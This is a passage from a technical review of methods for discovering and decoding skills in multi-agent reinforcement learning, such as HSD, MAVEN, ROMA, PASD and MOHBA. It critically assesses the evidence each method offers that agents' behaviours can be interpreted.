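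Yang and colleagues also summarised the event counts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points differs most. The four skills were far apart along two directions, one corresponding roughly to taking shots and the other to making steals. This is a convenient summary of the differences, but some separation is almost inevitable when the method chooses directions to spread out only four points. Comparing the gaps between skills with the variation between matches would be a better test.

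The action figures are more persuasive because they are shares, so they don't depend on how long each code was in use. They agree with the event counts, showing forward movement under code 0 and backward movement under code 2. But they still depend on when the players chose each code, which also affects the measurement of decodability.

### Wins and unfamiliar teammates

Yang and colleagues compared HSD with QMIX and independent Q-learning, both of which chose single actions directly instead of choosing skills. The final HSD teams won 46% of their matches against the scripted opponents. That was within the margin of error of both alternatives, so adding a layer of skills did not clearly reduce performance, though the experiment could have missed a small difference.

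When HSD's low-level policies were trained only to be decodable, without the team reward, the team did worse. This supports Yang and colleagues' argument that recognisable behaviour is not enough for a team to do well.

The other variant kept the two levels but replaced the learned skills with two hand-written ones. A player assigned to score received +1 for a goal, and a player assigned to steal received +1 for taking the ball from an opponent. This variant won more often than HSD, and Yang and colleagues treat its win rate as a rough guide to the highest possible. Each player has its own reward, so there is no need to work out which player earned a joint one. The variant also matters for interpretability, because a person knew what each skill was for before training started. Yang and colleagues argue for discovering skills automatically because such rewards are hard to write for a complicated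 sport, and a badly written one can produce unintended behaviour. STS2 was simple enough for two short rules to work.

Yang and colleagues also put trained players into teams with teammates whose policies they had not encountered during training. HSD players did better than players trained without skills, which Yang and colleagues call encouraging for cooperation between people and AI. This may be because a player who has learned several distinct skills can use one that suits a new partner, but the comparison doesn't separate that from other effects of having two levels, such as committing to a plan for ten steps at a time. The result is evidence of adaptability more than of interpretability, because no teammate had to decode anything.

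### How much did the decoder's reward matter?

The final teams' win rate of 46% was well below the 70% that a team must exceed in test matches before the decoder's reward gains weight. Yang and colleagues don't report how *α* changed during training, so it isn't clear how strongly the players were ever rewarded for being decodable.

Each test had 20 matches, so a team had to win at least 15 to exceed 70%. A team with a true win rate of 46% would do that by luck in about 0.8% of tests. A full training run had about 500 tests, so luck alone would lower *α* roughly four times, to about 0.96. The real value could be lower if some teams won more often partway through training than at the end. But if *α* stayed near 0.96, the low-level policy's reward was almost the same as the team reward.

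Even a small weight on the decoder's reward could have had an effect, because that reward arrives every ten steps and most of the team's rewards are rare or tiny. With *α* at 0.96, being identified with certainty adds 0.03 more every ten steps than being identified by a one-in-four guess, while keeping the ball for those ten steps adds about 0.01. The decoder's reward could therefore have influenced how players moved between major events such as goals and steals, which still counted for more. The most direct check would be to train teams with *α* fixed at 1, which removes the decoder's reward, and repeat the analysis of the skills. If the four codes were just as distinct, the decoder's reward would not be the reason they differ.

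The team may have benefited if *α* stayed high. The probability *p(z | τ)* is never negative, so a player collects some reward for every ten steps that the match continues, and a goal ends the match. At the minimum *α* of 0.6, a goal is worth 0.6 to the low-level policy, while a perfectly decodable player can earn 0.4 every ten steps by playing on. With the discount that Yang and colleagues used, 0.99 per step, a long stretch of further play would be worth nearly 3.8, so by the published formulas the low-level policy would earn more by not scoring. At an *α* of 0.96, the same stretch is worth about 0.38, and scoring is clearly the better choice.

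The schedule offers some protection against this problem. If lowering *α* made the team win less, the win rate would drop below the threshold and *α* would stop falling. But the program never raises *α*, so it couldn't undo a reduction that had already done harm.

### Does the evidence meet the definition?

Yang and colleagues equate interpretability with decodability, so the most direct evidence would be the decoder's accuracy on trajectories it had not trained on. They don't report this accuracy in the text, tables or captions.

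The omission is surprising because the training program produced nearly everything needed. It calculated each player's reward as soon as the ten steps were over and only later trained the decoder on that trajectory, so every *p(z | τ)* used as a reward was a prediction about a new example. Averaging these probabilities near the end of training would have given a reasonable measure of decodability, and the share of cases in which the true code had the highest probability would have given the accuracy.

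The statistics on events and actions can't replace this figure, because they are averages over 100 matches and the definition concerns what an observer can work out from one trajectory. Suppose that players steal the ball in 10% of ten-step trajectories under code 2 and in 2% under each of the other three codes. Over 100 matches, code 2 would stand out as the stealing skill. But if steals were the only difference, and players used the codes equally often, the best possible decoder would name the right code about 27% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Most trajectories contain no steal, so they give the decoder almost no information about the code.

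The real skills also differed in how players moved, and a decoder can use these differences in nearly every trajectory, so its accuracy was probably well above chance. The published figures don't show how far above. They are compatible with both 50% and 95% accuracy, but a decoder at 50% would be much less useful to someone trying to follow a match.

Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues didn't check their names for the skills by showing matches to other people and asking them to describe the skills or pick out code 2. They called code 2 defensive after studying their own statistics, when they already knew which code each player held. "Defensive" does seem a fair description of players who move back and steal the ball. The distinction between codes 1 and 3 is less obvious, because both are attacking skills, one with more shots and the other with more goals. A viewer might see them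 as the same skill with different luck, especially since chance affects whether a shot goes in.

The detailed analysis also covers only one policy for each number of skills. The codes are numbered arbitrarily, so another training run could easily make code 0 the defender, and this wouldn't matter. It would matter more if another run produced no defensive skill, or spread defending across three codes. To find out whether the same kinds of skill recur, Yang and colleagues would have had to repeat the analysis on several independently trained teams.

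A person can set a player's code by hand, as Yang and colleagues intended, but the player may not behave as expected if that code was rarely used in similar situations during training. The high-level policy almost always chose code 2 when the other team had the ball, so the low-level policy had little practice with attacking codes then. If someone forced code 3 on a player in that situation, the player might attack, or it might do something that matches none of the descriptions in the table.

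The study showed that three players could learn to choose among discrete codes while playing about as well as players without them, and that the codes came to be used in different patterns. This is useful for interpretation because a record of which code each player held is much shorter than a record of every action. The study did not establish how reliably an observer could recover that record by watching the players.

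### A later test in harder games

In *Heterogeneous Skill Learning for Multi-agent Tasks* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues tested HSD outside the game it was designed for, comparing it with their own method, HSL. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, HSD could not win on any of the five maps rated "super hard". It also failed to learn a winning policy in GoBigger, a game in which teams of balls grow by eating food and smaller balls. Each experiment used five random seeds, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the failures. However, Liu and colleagues may have put less effort into tuning HSD because it was competing with their own method.

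Liu and colleagues blame the failures on HSD's skills, which they call poorly distinguishable because HSD chooses and learns them from each agent's own observations. If they are right, HSD does not meet its own standard in these games. But their evidence is mainly about winning, and a team can win with indistinguishable skills or, as HSD's own variant without the team reward suggests, lose with perfectly distinct ones. They do not report a decoder's accuracy for HSD either.

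In a more useful check, Liu and colleagues had HSL agents pick their skills at random, and this version performed worst of all those they tried. If the skills had all produced the same behaviour, choosing among them at random would have done little harm. So the choice of skill evidently changed what the agents did, in ways that affected the result. However, the researchers described the skills from their own reading of demonstrations. On one StarCraft map, for example, they named the three skills escaping, attacking and kiting, which means retreating from an enemy while continuing to damage it.

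## Does a skill belong to one agent or to the team?

HSD's decoder predicted only one player's code, using no information about that player's teammates. Other methods assign one code to the whole team, or label both individuals and groups. Every design must specify whose trajectory the decoder takes as input and whose label it predicts, and a small example shows how much this choice matters.

### Two players and one bit

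Suppose two players, A and B, each run to the left or right side of a pitch. Under team skill 0 they run to the same side, and under team skill 1 they run to opposite sides. The two skills are equally common, and each player goes left half the time under either skill.

| Team skill | Possible outcomes, equally likely |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both go left, or both go right |
| 1 | A goes left and B right, or A goes right and B left |

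Someone who watches only player A learns nothing about the skill, because A is as likely to go left under one skill as under the other. The uncertainty about the skill is 1 bit both before and after watching A, so *I(Z; τ*_A*)* = 0. The same is true of B. But anyone who sees both players can name the skill with certainty, so *I(Z; τ*_A*, τ*_B*)* = 1 bit. A decoder that reads one player at a time would be right 50% of the time, regardless of the size of its network or the amount of training data.

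This assumes that a player's trajectory contains only its own movements. If A's recorded observations included B's position, A's trajectory would contain the full bit. HSD's decoder had no such information, so its reward could not favour a skill like this one.

The players also need a way to match their choices. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that agents acting separately on the same state choose independently unless they all receive a common random input. Under code 0, both players can learn that they should end up on the same side, but the code doesn't specify which side. They would need a second shared signal, such as a coin toss both can see, or one player could set off first while the other watches.

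Reading both players at once has a different drawback, because the score doesn't show where the information came from. Here are three possible teams, each with two equally common codes:

| What the code controls | Bits from A alone | Bits from B alone | Bits from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the players choose the same side | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Which side both players choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which side A chooses, while B runs to a random side | 1 | 0 | 1 |

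A team decoder would get a perfect score in all three cases, even though the third involves no teamwork. A designer could discourage this by penalising the team whenever a second decoder identifies the code from one player's movements. This would favour skills that exist only in the relation between players, but it would also rule out good plans such as "everyone attack on the left".

### One code for the whole team

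*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives the whole team a single code, *z*, to help QMIX explore rather than for interpretability. At the start of each episode, a high-level policy chooses *z* based on the initial state, and all the agents share it until the episode ends.

The shared code works like an agreement made before the game. With QMIX alone, a player's choice can't depend on what a teammate chooses at the same moment. If the players share a code, they can learn, for example, that code 3 means left for everyone, and each can then act on its own.

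Mahajan and colleagues point out that all the codes could still produce the same joint behaviour, so they added the usual lower bound on mutual information, with *τ* now standing for the team's joint trajectory. The decoder is a recurrent network that reads the whole episode. Its input includes the full state and each agent's action probabilities at every step. Using probabilities instead of the chosen actions lets the program adjust the agents' networks directly to raise the bound, whereas DIAYN uses the bound as a reward. It also allows the shortcut that VALOR ruled out, because a MAVEN team could make its codes easy to decode by varying its action probabilities slightly from code to code, with little effect on the game.

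One experiment produced a code with a clear meaning for the team as a whole. Two soldiers in StarCraft II could reach an enemy through a short corridor or a long one, and Mahajan and colleagues blocked the short one after 5 million training steps. A team trained with QMIX didn't recover, but the MAVEN team soon began to win by the long route. The researchers attribute this to one value of *z* that had become associated with the long corridor, which let the team return to that behaviour when needed.

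In a test with 16 codes on another map, the team did worse when it picked codes at random, and worse still when the researchers also removed the information term. This suggests that distinct joint behaviours helped the team learn, at least on that map. The result doesn't show how accurately anyone could decode those behaviours.

The way MAVEN chooses its codes also complicates decoding. On one map, the high-level policy learned to choose the same code for similar starting positions. This may be a good strategy, but the decoder also receives the starting state, so it could partly identify the code from the units' positions before any of them had moved.

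### A role for each agent

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) took the opposite approach and gave every agent its own label, called a role. A role is three continuous numbers rather than a code from a fixed list. At each step, one network turns the agent's current observation into a probability distribution over roles, and the program draws the agent's role from it. A second network uses the role to set some of the weights in the agent's policy, so agents with similar roles tend to behave alike.

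The role *ρ*_i of agent *i* should be identifiable from the agent's trajectory *τ*_i, given its current observation *o*_i. The quantity to maximise is

*I(τ*_i*; ρ*_i *| o*_i*)*

The condition matters because the agent picks its role from what it observes. Suppose a footballer always takes a defensive role in its own half and an attacking role in the other half, and spends equal time in each. A decoder could name the role every time from the player's position, for a full bit of information, even if the role had no effect on how the player moved. Mutual information splits into the part that the observation supplies and the part that the trajectory adds:

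*I(ρ*_i*; τ*_i*, o*_i*)* = *I(ρ*_i*; o*_i*)* + *I(ρ*_i*; τ*_i *| o*_i*)*

For this footballer, the first part is 1 bit and the second is 0 bits. Conditioning on the observation keeps only the second part, so a decoder gets no credit for inferring the role from the player's situation.

The idea is sound, but ROMA applies it to the wrong part of the agent's behaviour. Its trajectory *τ*_i stops at the step before the agent draws its role. The role depends only on the current observation, so once that observation is known, the agent's past gives no further information about the role. Wang and colleagues state this independence and use it to simplify their formula, but taken literally, it makes the quantity they set out to maximise always zero. A role can only affect what the agent does next, so a better measure would use the trajectory after the agent receives its role, conditioned on its observation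 at that time.

The training loss may still be useful. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the role's actual distribution and the one a small network predicts from the agent's history. Reducing it may favour roles that are easy to predict from that history, which would fit the researchers' aim of stopping roles from changing too quickly. Using this loss without ROMA's other new term improved performance only slightly.

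The other term contributed more. It compares agents in pairs and encourages each pair either to have similar roles or to behave differently, according to a learned measure of how much their trajectories differ. On a map with three unit types, this measure was about 0.96 between agents of different types and 0.08 between agents of the same type. ROMA had evidently found a real division of labour, but an observer could already see it from the unit types on the screen.

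The roles were more informative when all the units were of one type. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the roles first corresponded to the soldiers' positions as they formed an arc, and later to their remaining health. The healthiest soldiers moved forward to draw fire, while the others fell back and shot from a distance. Each role belongs to one soldier, but someone comparing the roles can see a team tactic that protects the injured.

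### Labels for individuals and groups

HMASD, the method that a different group of Yang and colleagues published in 2023, uses a team code *Z* as well as an individual code *z*_i for each agent. One decoder predicts *Z* from the full state *s*, and another predicts *z*_i from the agent's own observation and *Z*. The reward for the low-level policy has three parts:

*r*_i = *λ*_e · (team reward) + *λ*_D log *q*_D*(Z | s)* + *λ*_d log *q*_d*(z*_i *| o*_i*, Z)*

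The designer chooses the three weights. The second term rewards the agents for reaching states that reveal the team code, and the third rewards each agent for reaching observations that reveal its own code.

A toy game shows how the labels fit together. Alice and Bob move around a grid with a red diamond, a blue diamond and a button of each colour. An agent can collect a diamond only while the other stands on the matching button, and the team earns nothing until it has both. With two team codes and four individual codes, HMASD learned this arrangement:

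| Team code | Meaning | Individual codes in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collect the blue diamond | One agent goes to the blue button, the other to the blue diamond |
| 1 | Collect the red diamond | One agent goes to the red button, the other to the red diamond |

The team code *Z* identifies the goal, and the individual codes identify who does which job. The policy that chooses an agent's actions receives only the individual code, so *Z* can affect play only through the individual codes. In this game, someone who knew both individual codes could work out the team code.

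HMASD assigns codes one agent at a time, basing each on those already assigned, so agents are less likely to get the same one. This requires a central controller that sees everything and steps in at regular intervals. The method did better with both levels of skill than with either alone, but Yang and colleagues found that the trained team used only a few of its skills in complex games. On StarCraft maps, most of the learned skills took agents to areas with no enemies, which made the skills easy to tell apart but useless to the team.

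Many coordinated behaviours involve more than one agent but fewer than the whole team. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2024), in *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery*, look for these in recordings of trained teams. Learning from recordings is called offline learning, because the program doesn't play the game while it discovers the skills. Their method, VO-MASD, works roughly as follows:

1. A network summarises the next few steps of each agent's trajectory (five steps in the main experiments) as a list of numbers.
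2. A grouping function divides the agents into groups, which can range from a single agent to the whole team.
3. The program joins the summaries within each group and replaces the result with the closest entry in a learned list of codes for groups of that size.
4. Another network tries to reproduce each agent's recorded actions from its observations and its part of the code.

Training rewards accurate reproduction and pulls the codes and summaries towards each other. Reinforcement learning trains the grouping function to form the groups that make reproduction most accurate. A code for two agents is two individual codes side by side, so it can describe a joint manoeuvre and still show what each agent contributes. Another version of the method, VO-MASD-Hier, keeps separate codes for the individual and the group.

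Chen and colleagues learned skills from recordings of battles with three and five soldiers a side, then used them to train teams of seven and ten. Skills learned in groups gave better results than skills learned one agent at a time, especially in the larger battles. The team usually did better still when the researchers split up the group codes and let each agent choose its part separately, which they attributed to the wider choice of combinations. In the two hardest battles, however, VO-MASD-Hier, which kept the group codes whole, did best. The results suggest that looking for skills in groups is useful, but not that the combinations themselves are the right units for describing play.

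Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few is More*, argue for leaving groups out altogether. Their offline method, SD-CQL, learns an individual skill by predicting the agent's next observation from its current one, without using the full game state. From battles with three soldiers a side, it learned skills that the researchers call "retreat" and "attack". In a battle with twelve soldiers, agents retreated when their health was low and attacked when it was sufficient. SD-CQL had the best results on 10 of 14 sets of tasks and came within 4% of the best on the others.

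A skill that refers only to the agent's own situation doesn't have to change when the team grows, which may be why these skills transferred well. The agents may still have needed to coordinate. SD-CQL also trains their action choices on the team reward, using QMIX's mixer, and the labels would not show coordination learned that way.

### When a partner shapes the behaviour

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* uses the game Overcooked, where two players make and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The next state of the kitchen depends on both players' actions, so the same skill can lead to different results with a fast partner and a slow one.

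The argument against the usual objective is that it gives an agent no further reason to coordinate once its codes are distinguishable. The mutual information between codes and states can't exceed *H(Z)*, which is about 2.6 bits for six equally likely codes. An agent can reach this maximum by varying its behaviour in ways that help its partner, but also by always standing on a slightly different tile under each code and otherwise ignoring its partner. The researchers add that decoders trained in the standard way tend to rely on incidental features, which makes small, repeatable movements an easy way to earn the reward.

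The argument shows that the objective permits such habits, but agents may not always develop them. The simulated robots that struck poses to identify their codes are evidence that some do. The problem should be smaller when agents also train on a team reward, as in HSD, because useless movements then take time away from the task.

The proposed remedy, partner-aware skill discovery (PASD), trains the agent in 30 parallel games with partners drawn from a pool of 16. It then compares states from different games. A learned network *φ* turns each state into a list of numbers, and the agent earns more when a state resembles others recorded under the same code and differs from those recorded under other codes. For a state *s*, the reward is the average over matching states *s*⁺ of

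exp(sim(*φ(s)*, *φ(s*⁺*)*)/*T*) / Σ exp(sim(*φ(s)*, *φ(s′)*)/*T*)

"Sim" measures similarity, *T* is a constant that controls how sharply the reward distinguishes close matches from distant ones, and the sum runs over states from all the codes. Both the high-level and low-level policies receive this reward, whose weight falls from 1.0 to 0.05 during training, along with the task reward.

PASD scored higher than the other methods in all five kitchens, both with unfamiliar AI partners and with people. FCP trains with a varied pool of partners but does not use skills, and HiPT has a two-level policy but trains the lower level only on the task reward.

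| Kitchen | FCP, AI partners | DIAYN, AI partners | HiPT, AI partners | PASD, AI partners | HiPT, people | PASD, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 137.7 | 33.8 | 117.9 | 165.8 | 80.0 | 118.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 90.6 | 1.5 | 86.2 | 145.8 | 136.4 | 198.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 83.9 | 22.5 | 96.0 | 101.3 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 51.3 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 57.4 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
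| Forced Coordination | 36.7 | 1.3 | 35.6 | 46.9 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

The study with people had 19 valid participants, who each played with both HiPT and PASD. The paper reports PASD's advantage over HiPT as 22–47%, but the averages in the table give 30–75%. When paired with a model trained to imitate human players, PASD scored 16–42% more than the next-best method.

These gains are substantial in most kitchens, but they don't show that the new reward fixed the problem with the old one. DIAYN learned its skills before training on the task, while PASD did both together, so DIAYN's very low scores may partly reflect the order of training. A more direct test would replace only PASD's reward with that of an ordinary decoder.

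The new reward also has the weakness it was meant to fix. According to the paper's derivation, it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and *φ(s)*, which has the same maximum, *H(Z)*. A cook that always stands on a particular tile under code 2, whoever its partner is, could still score very well, because its states would match across partners and differ from those under other codes.

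If PASD's codes do reflect the partner, the high-level policy is a more likely reason. It earns more of the new reward when it chooses the same code in similar situations, and those situations include what the partner is doing. In Coordination Ring, for example, people circulated either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the agent had to fit in with them. The researchers report that similar human behaviour consistently triggered the same skill, based on plots in which stretches of play under the same code lie close together. Training pushes these stretches together, so the plots are weaker evidence than a decoder's accuracy on new games, which the researchers do not report.

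### Who did what, and did they do it together?

Separate labels are easy to read and show what each agent is doing. In the two-player example, individual codes for "left" and "right" would also reveal whether the players had chosen the same side. But a reward for decoding each player separately would be just as high if the players chose sides independently and matched only half the time.

One way to look for coordination is to measure how well one player's code predicts another's over many episodes. Two players who always choose the same side have 1 bit of mutual information between their codes, and two who choose independently have none. Even a strong association could have a cause other than coordination. HSD's three players often used the defensive code together, but they may have been responding separately to losing the ball rather than coordinating their defence.

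A team label describes the joint plan directly, and a person who wants to change the plan has only one code to set. But a label like "opposite sides" doesn't show who went left, and if an attack fails, it is little help in finding the player who departed from the plan. Using both team and individual labels, as HMASD does, avoids some of these problems but leaves more codes to interpret, many of which may be useless.

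To find out which trajectories carry the information about a label, researchers could train one decoder on each agent alone and another on the whole team. In the two-player example, comparing these decoders would distinguish the three teams for which a team decoder gives the same output. Training a decoder for every possible group takes far more computation as the team grows, since three players form 7 groups and ten form 1,023. VO-MASD's grouping function is one way to narrow down which groups to test. Researchers face the same choice between individual and joint trajectories when they cluster recordings after training.

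## Can behaviour be decoded when training supplied no skill labels?

When agents have no skill variable, researchers need another source of labels to decode their behaviour. They can use the agent's identity, which they usually know. They can also group similar recordings and name the groups after looking at them, or list behaviours in advance and sort the recordings by them.

Post hoc decoding has one advantage over training agents to be decodable. If an agent was never rewarded by a decoder, its training gave it no incentive to behave in distinctive ways just to help the decoder, so the patterns in its trajectories come from learning the task or from chance.

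### Recognising an agent

In *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) trained a network to turn a recording of one episode into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. They wanted episodes by the same agent to have similar embeddings, even when the agent had faced different opponents. The network processes each observation with its action and averages the results over the episode, so the order of events makes no difference, as with DIAYN's per-state decoder.

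They tried two training goals. The goal of imitation uses two episodes, *e*₁ and *e*₂, by the same agent. The program embeds *e*₂ and gives the embedding, *f(e*₂*)*, to a second network, which has to predict the agent's actions in *e*₁. Training maximises

Σ log *π(a | o, f(e*₂*))*

where the sum runs over the observations *o* and actions *a* in *e*₁. The embedding helps only if it captures habits that the agent shows in both episodes.

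The goal of identification compares distances on the map. The program picks a reference episode, another episode by the same agent at distance *d*_same, and an episode by a different agent at distance *d*_other. The loss is

1 / (1 + exp(*d*_other − *d*_same))²

If the two distances are equal, the loss is 0.25. If the same agent's episode is at distance 1 and the other agent's is at distance 3, the loss is about 0.01. If the distances are swapped, it is about 0.78. Lowering the loss moves each agent's episodes closer together and moves different agents' episodes further apart. Grover and colleagues also trained a version that combined both goals.

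The method was tested on 25 agents that controlled four-legged robots in simulated wrestling matches, and on a cooperative game in which a speaker sends a seven-bit message to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. Blocking one or two of the bits in each speaker's message made the speakers differ, so the listeners that trained with them developed different habits.

To score the embeddings, they divided the average distance between episodes by the same agent by the average distance between episodes by different agents. A ratio of 1 means the embedding does not distinguish between agents, and a lower ratio means it separates them better.

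| Training goal | Familiar wrestlers, new pairings | New wrestlers | Familiar listeners, new pairings | New listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The method separated new wrestlers about as well as familiar ones. Imitation did slightly better than identification, although only identification trained the network to tell the wrestlers apart. The results for new listeners were much weaker, perhaps because each listener had trained with only two speakers. The ratio is an average over all the agents, not an accuracy, so it can look good even if two agents are impossible to tell apart.

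The embeddings contained more than a signature. Grover and colleagues trained new wrestlers that received an embedding of their opponent as an extra input. These wrestlers did better against unfamiliar opponents than wrestlers without the input, and did worse when they received the wrong embedding. A signature that only identified each opponent would not help against unfamiliar ones, so opponents that fight in similar ways must have had somewhat similar embeddings. In direct matches, the wrestler that used the combined version of the embedding won 67% of the time against the one without an embedding, but it had a smaller advantage over wrestlers that used other versions.

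Grover and colleagues call their method unsupervised, but it requires knowing which episodes belong to the same agent. The labels carry no meaning beyond that identity, so a decoder of this kind can identify wrestler 14, but a person still has to watch wrestler 14 to find out how it fights. Using one embedding per episode also blurs any changes during the episode, such as when a footballer defends for the first half of a match and attacks for the second.

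### Naming two-second stretches of play

Shorter recordings let researchers follow an agent as it switches between behaviours. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agents won more often than strong human players. To study how the agents played, the researchers cut each five-minute game into two-second segments, or 150 per player.

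They described each segment by facts about the game, such as the player's distance from the two bases, which other players it could see and where the flags were. A variational autoencoder then compressed each description into a few numbers. One of its networks produces the numbers and another tries to rebuild the description from them, so the numbers have to keep the most useful information. Finally, a program sorted the compressed segments into 32 clusters.

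The program only numbered the clusters, so the researchers looked at what the players were doing in each one and gave them names such as "opponent base camping", which means waiting in the other team's base for its flag to reappear. Other clusters contained players following a teammate or defending their own base. The researchers had also shaped the clusters beforehand by choosing game facts that made groupings about flags, bases and teammates likely. Describing the segments by how smoothly the players moved would have revealed different behaviours in the same games.

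The clusters showed how play changed during training. Base camping appeared early. Following a teammate became common midway through and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common again towards the end. Jaderberg and colleagues also counted how often each cluster occurred over thousands of episodes and compared these profiles with those of human players. The agents' mix of behaviours was most like that of humans after about 200,000 of their 450,000 training games, and further training made it less so. This comparison doesn't require the clusters to be named.

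In the same study, the researchers trained a probe to predict each of 200 yes-or-no facts about the game from an agent's internal state. The facts came from the game engine and included some about the recent past and the near future. The probe for whether both flags were away from their bases with nobody carrying them scored 91%, compared with 70% when the agent was a simpler one trained by playing against itself. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random moment when the fact was true above a random moment when it was false, so guessing gives 50%.

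The game engine defines these labels, which makes them more objective than the names of the clusters. But unlike the clusters, the probe's results describe the agent's network rather than its behaviour. Judging how much of a probe's score is due to the network also requires controls for what the probe itself could learn.

### A description of the team and of each agent

Jaderberg and colleagues clustered the play of one agent at a time. Omidshafiei and colleagues wanted to describe the team and its members together, using only recorded states and actions. Their method, the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), fits a model of how the recordings might have come about:

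1. The team has a joint description, *z*_team, which stays the same throughout the recording.
2. Each agent *i* has its own description, *z*_i, which depends on *z*_team.
3. At each step, the agent's action depends on the state and on *z*_i.

Each description is a list of four or eight numbers. The real agents never received these numbers as inputs, so the numbers are not skill variables. Setting *z*_i by hand would change what the model does but have no effect on the agents.

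Two networks read the recorded trajectory *τ* and estimate the descriptions, and another network tries to reproduce each agent's actions from them. Training maximises

E[Σ log *π*_i*(a*_i *| s, z*_i*)*] − *β* · (Σ KL[*q(z*_i *| τ)* ‖ *p(z*_i *| z*_team*)*] + KL[*q(z*_team *| τ)* ‖ *p(z*_team*)*])

The first sum runs over all agents and steps, and the second over agents. As before, *q* marks an estimate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

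The first part rewards the model for reproducing what the agents did. The next part penalises individual descriptions that are hard to predict from the team's description. The last part pulls the team descriptions towards up to eight overlapping clouds, so they tend to form clusters. The weight *β* sets the strength of both penalties.

The penalty on individual descriptions connects the two levels. Once *z*_team is fixed, the model treats the agents' descriptions as independent. If the agents' behaviour is related, for instance because two players never run to the same place, the model can represent this only by encoding it in *z*_team.

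### Three joint behaviours out of four

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested this on a game with two agents and two circular regions, A and B. The pay at each step depended on where the agents were:

| | Agent 1 in A | Agent 1 in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0 in A** | 1 each | 1 each |
| **Agent 0 in B** | 1 each | 0 |

If either agent was outside both circles, neither earned anything. The researchers trained 50 pairs and collected 20,000 recordings from all stages of training.

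Each agent had learned to go to circle A and to go to circle B, so the two agents had four possible joint behaviours. MOHBA found three main clusters, one with both agents in A and two with one agent in each circle. It found no cluster with both agents in B, a combination that earned no reward.

Listing each agent's behaviours separately would not have shown this. If the three joint behaviours were equally common, one agent's choice would give about 0.25 bits of information about the other's, because an agent in B would always have a partner in A, while an agent in A could have a partner in either circle.

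A simpler autoencoder with only a joint description also found the three clusters, and they were equally tight, so MOHBA's two levels were not necessary for finding them. A recurrent network trained to predict actions did not reveal the clusters. The extra level did help MOHBA reproduce the agents' actions. MOHBA's error was 2.4 in this game, against 5.0 for the simpler autoencoder, and 1.3 against 6.9 in the game with three hills.

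The main benefit of describing agents individually is that a person can trace a change in the team to one of its members. In one training run, the pair kept switching between two joint behaviours. The individual descriptions showed that agent 0 had settled on one region while agent 1 kept switching.

A similar comparison helped with a simulated ant whose four legs were each controlled by a separate agent. One cluster contained recordings with medium returns, and videos showed that one leg had learned a fairly good walking motion while the other three stayed still. This looks like the "lazy agent" problem. MOHBA separated these recordings from the rest without using the reward, but somebody had to watch the videos to interpret the cluster.

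The number of clusters depends partly on settings the analyst chooses. When Omidshafiei and colleagues used eight numbers per description instead of four, MOHBA tended to find more clusters for the half-cheetah. The main clusters stayed recognisable, but the method doesn't determine how many behaviours the agents have.

### How much of the behaviour do the clusters keep?

Omidshafiei and colleagues also checked whether the joint descriptions contained facts they had not trained MOHBA to record. In the game with three hills, they measured how far apart the agents were at the end of each episode. They divided the recordings into five classes by this distance and trained a small classifier to predict the class from the joint description alone. On recordings it had not trained on, it was right 54.27% of the time. For five classes based on the team's return, it was right 60.98% of the time.

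Both scores are far above the 20% that random guessing would achieve with five classes of equal size. The paper describes the classes as "equal-sized bins", which could mean equal numbers of recordings or equal ranges of values. If the ranges are equal, some classes would contain more recordings than others, and always guessing the largest class would be right more than 20% of the time. This matters especially for the return, because about three-quarters of the recordings earned at least half of the highest return.

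The scores also show how much MOHBA left out. The trajectory includes the agents' final positions, so anyone who has it could calculate their spread exactly, while the joint description allows only a reasonable estimate. An analyst who cares about a particular fact may do better to measure it directly than to rely on a general summary.

### Matching clusters with human labels

For hide-and-seek, Omidshafiei and colleagues could compare MOHBA's results with human labels. They used saved policies from four stages of the training run described by Baker and colleagues, which people had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 episodes of each policy, with two hiders and two seekers, then mixed the recordings and gave them to MOHBA without the labels. When they coloured MOHBA's map by label, recordings with the same label tended to lie together,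 both for the whole group of players and for each player.

This is encouraging evidence from a complicated game that the researchers didn't design. But they judged the match by looking at the map and didn't report how many recordings fell into the right cluster.

The labels also applied to whole policies, so every episode by the second policy counted as "fort building", even if the hiders built nothing in it. The match therefore shows that a recording can be used to identify which of four policies produced it, much as the wrestlers were identified. To test whether the clusters correspond to fort building itself, people would have to watch each recording and label what happened.

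The position of ramp defence suggests that the map reflected behaviour and not just the stage of training. Ramp defence came directly after ramp use in training, but on the map it was slightly closer to fort building. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because the seekers can't easily reach the hiders in either case.

### Decoding games played in words

Agents built on language models leave recordings full of readable text, including messages, notes and reasoning, but the amount of text makes them difficult to analyse. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines 6,400 trajectories from two runs that trained a language model to play Diplomacy against six other players. Each trajectory is about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Only one run improved the model's play. Most of the analysis used 900 trajectories from that run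 to find behaviours that became more or less common during training.

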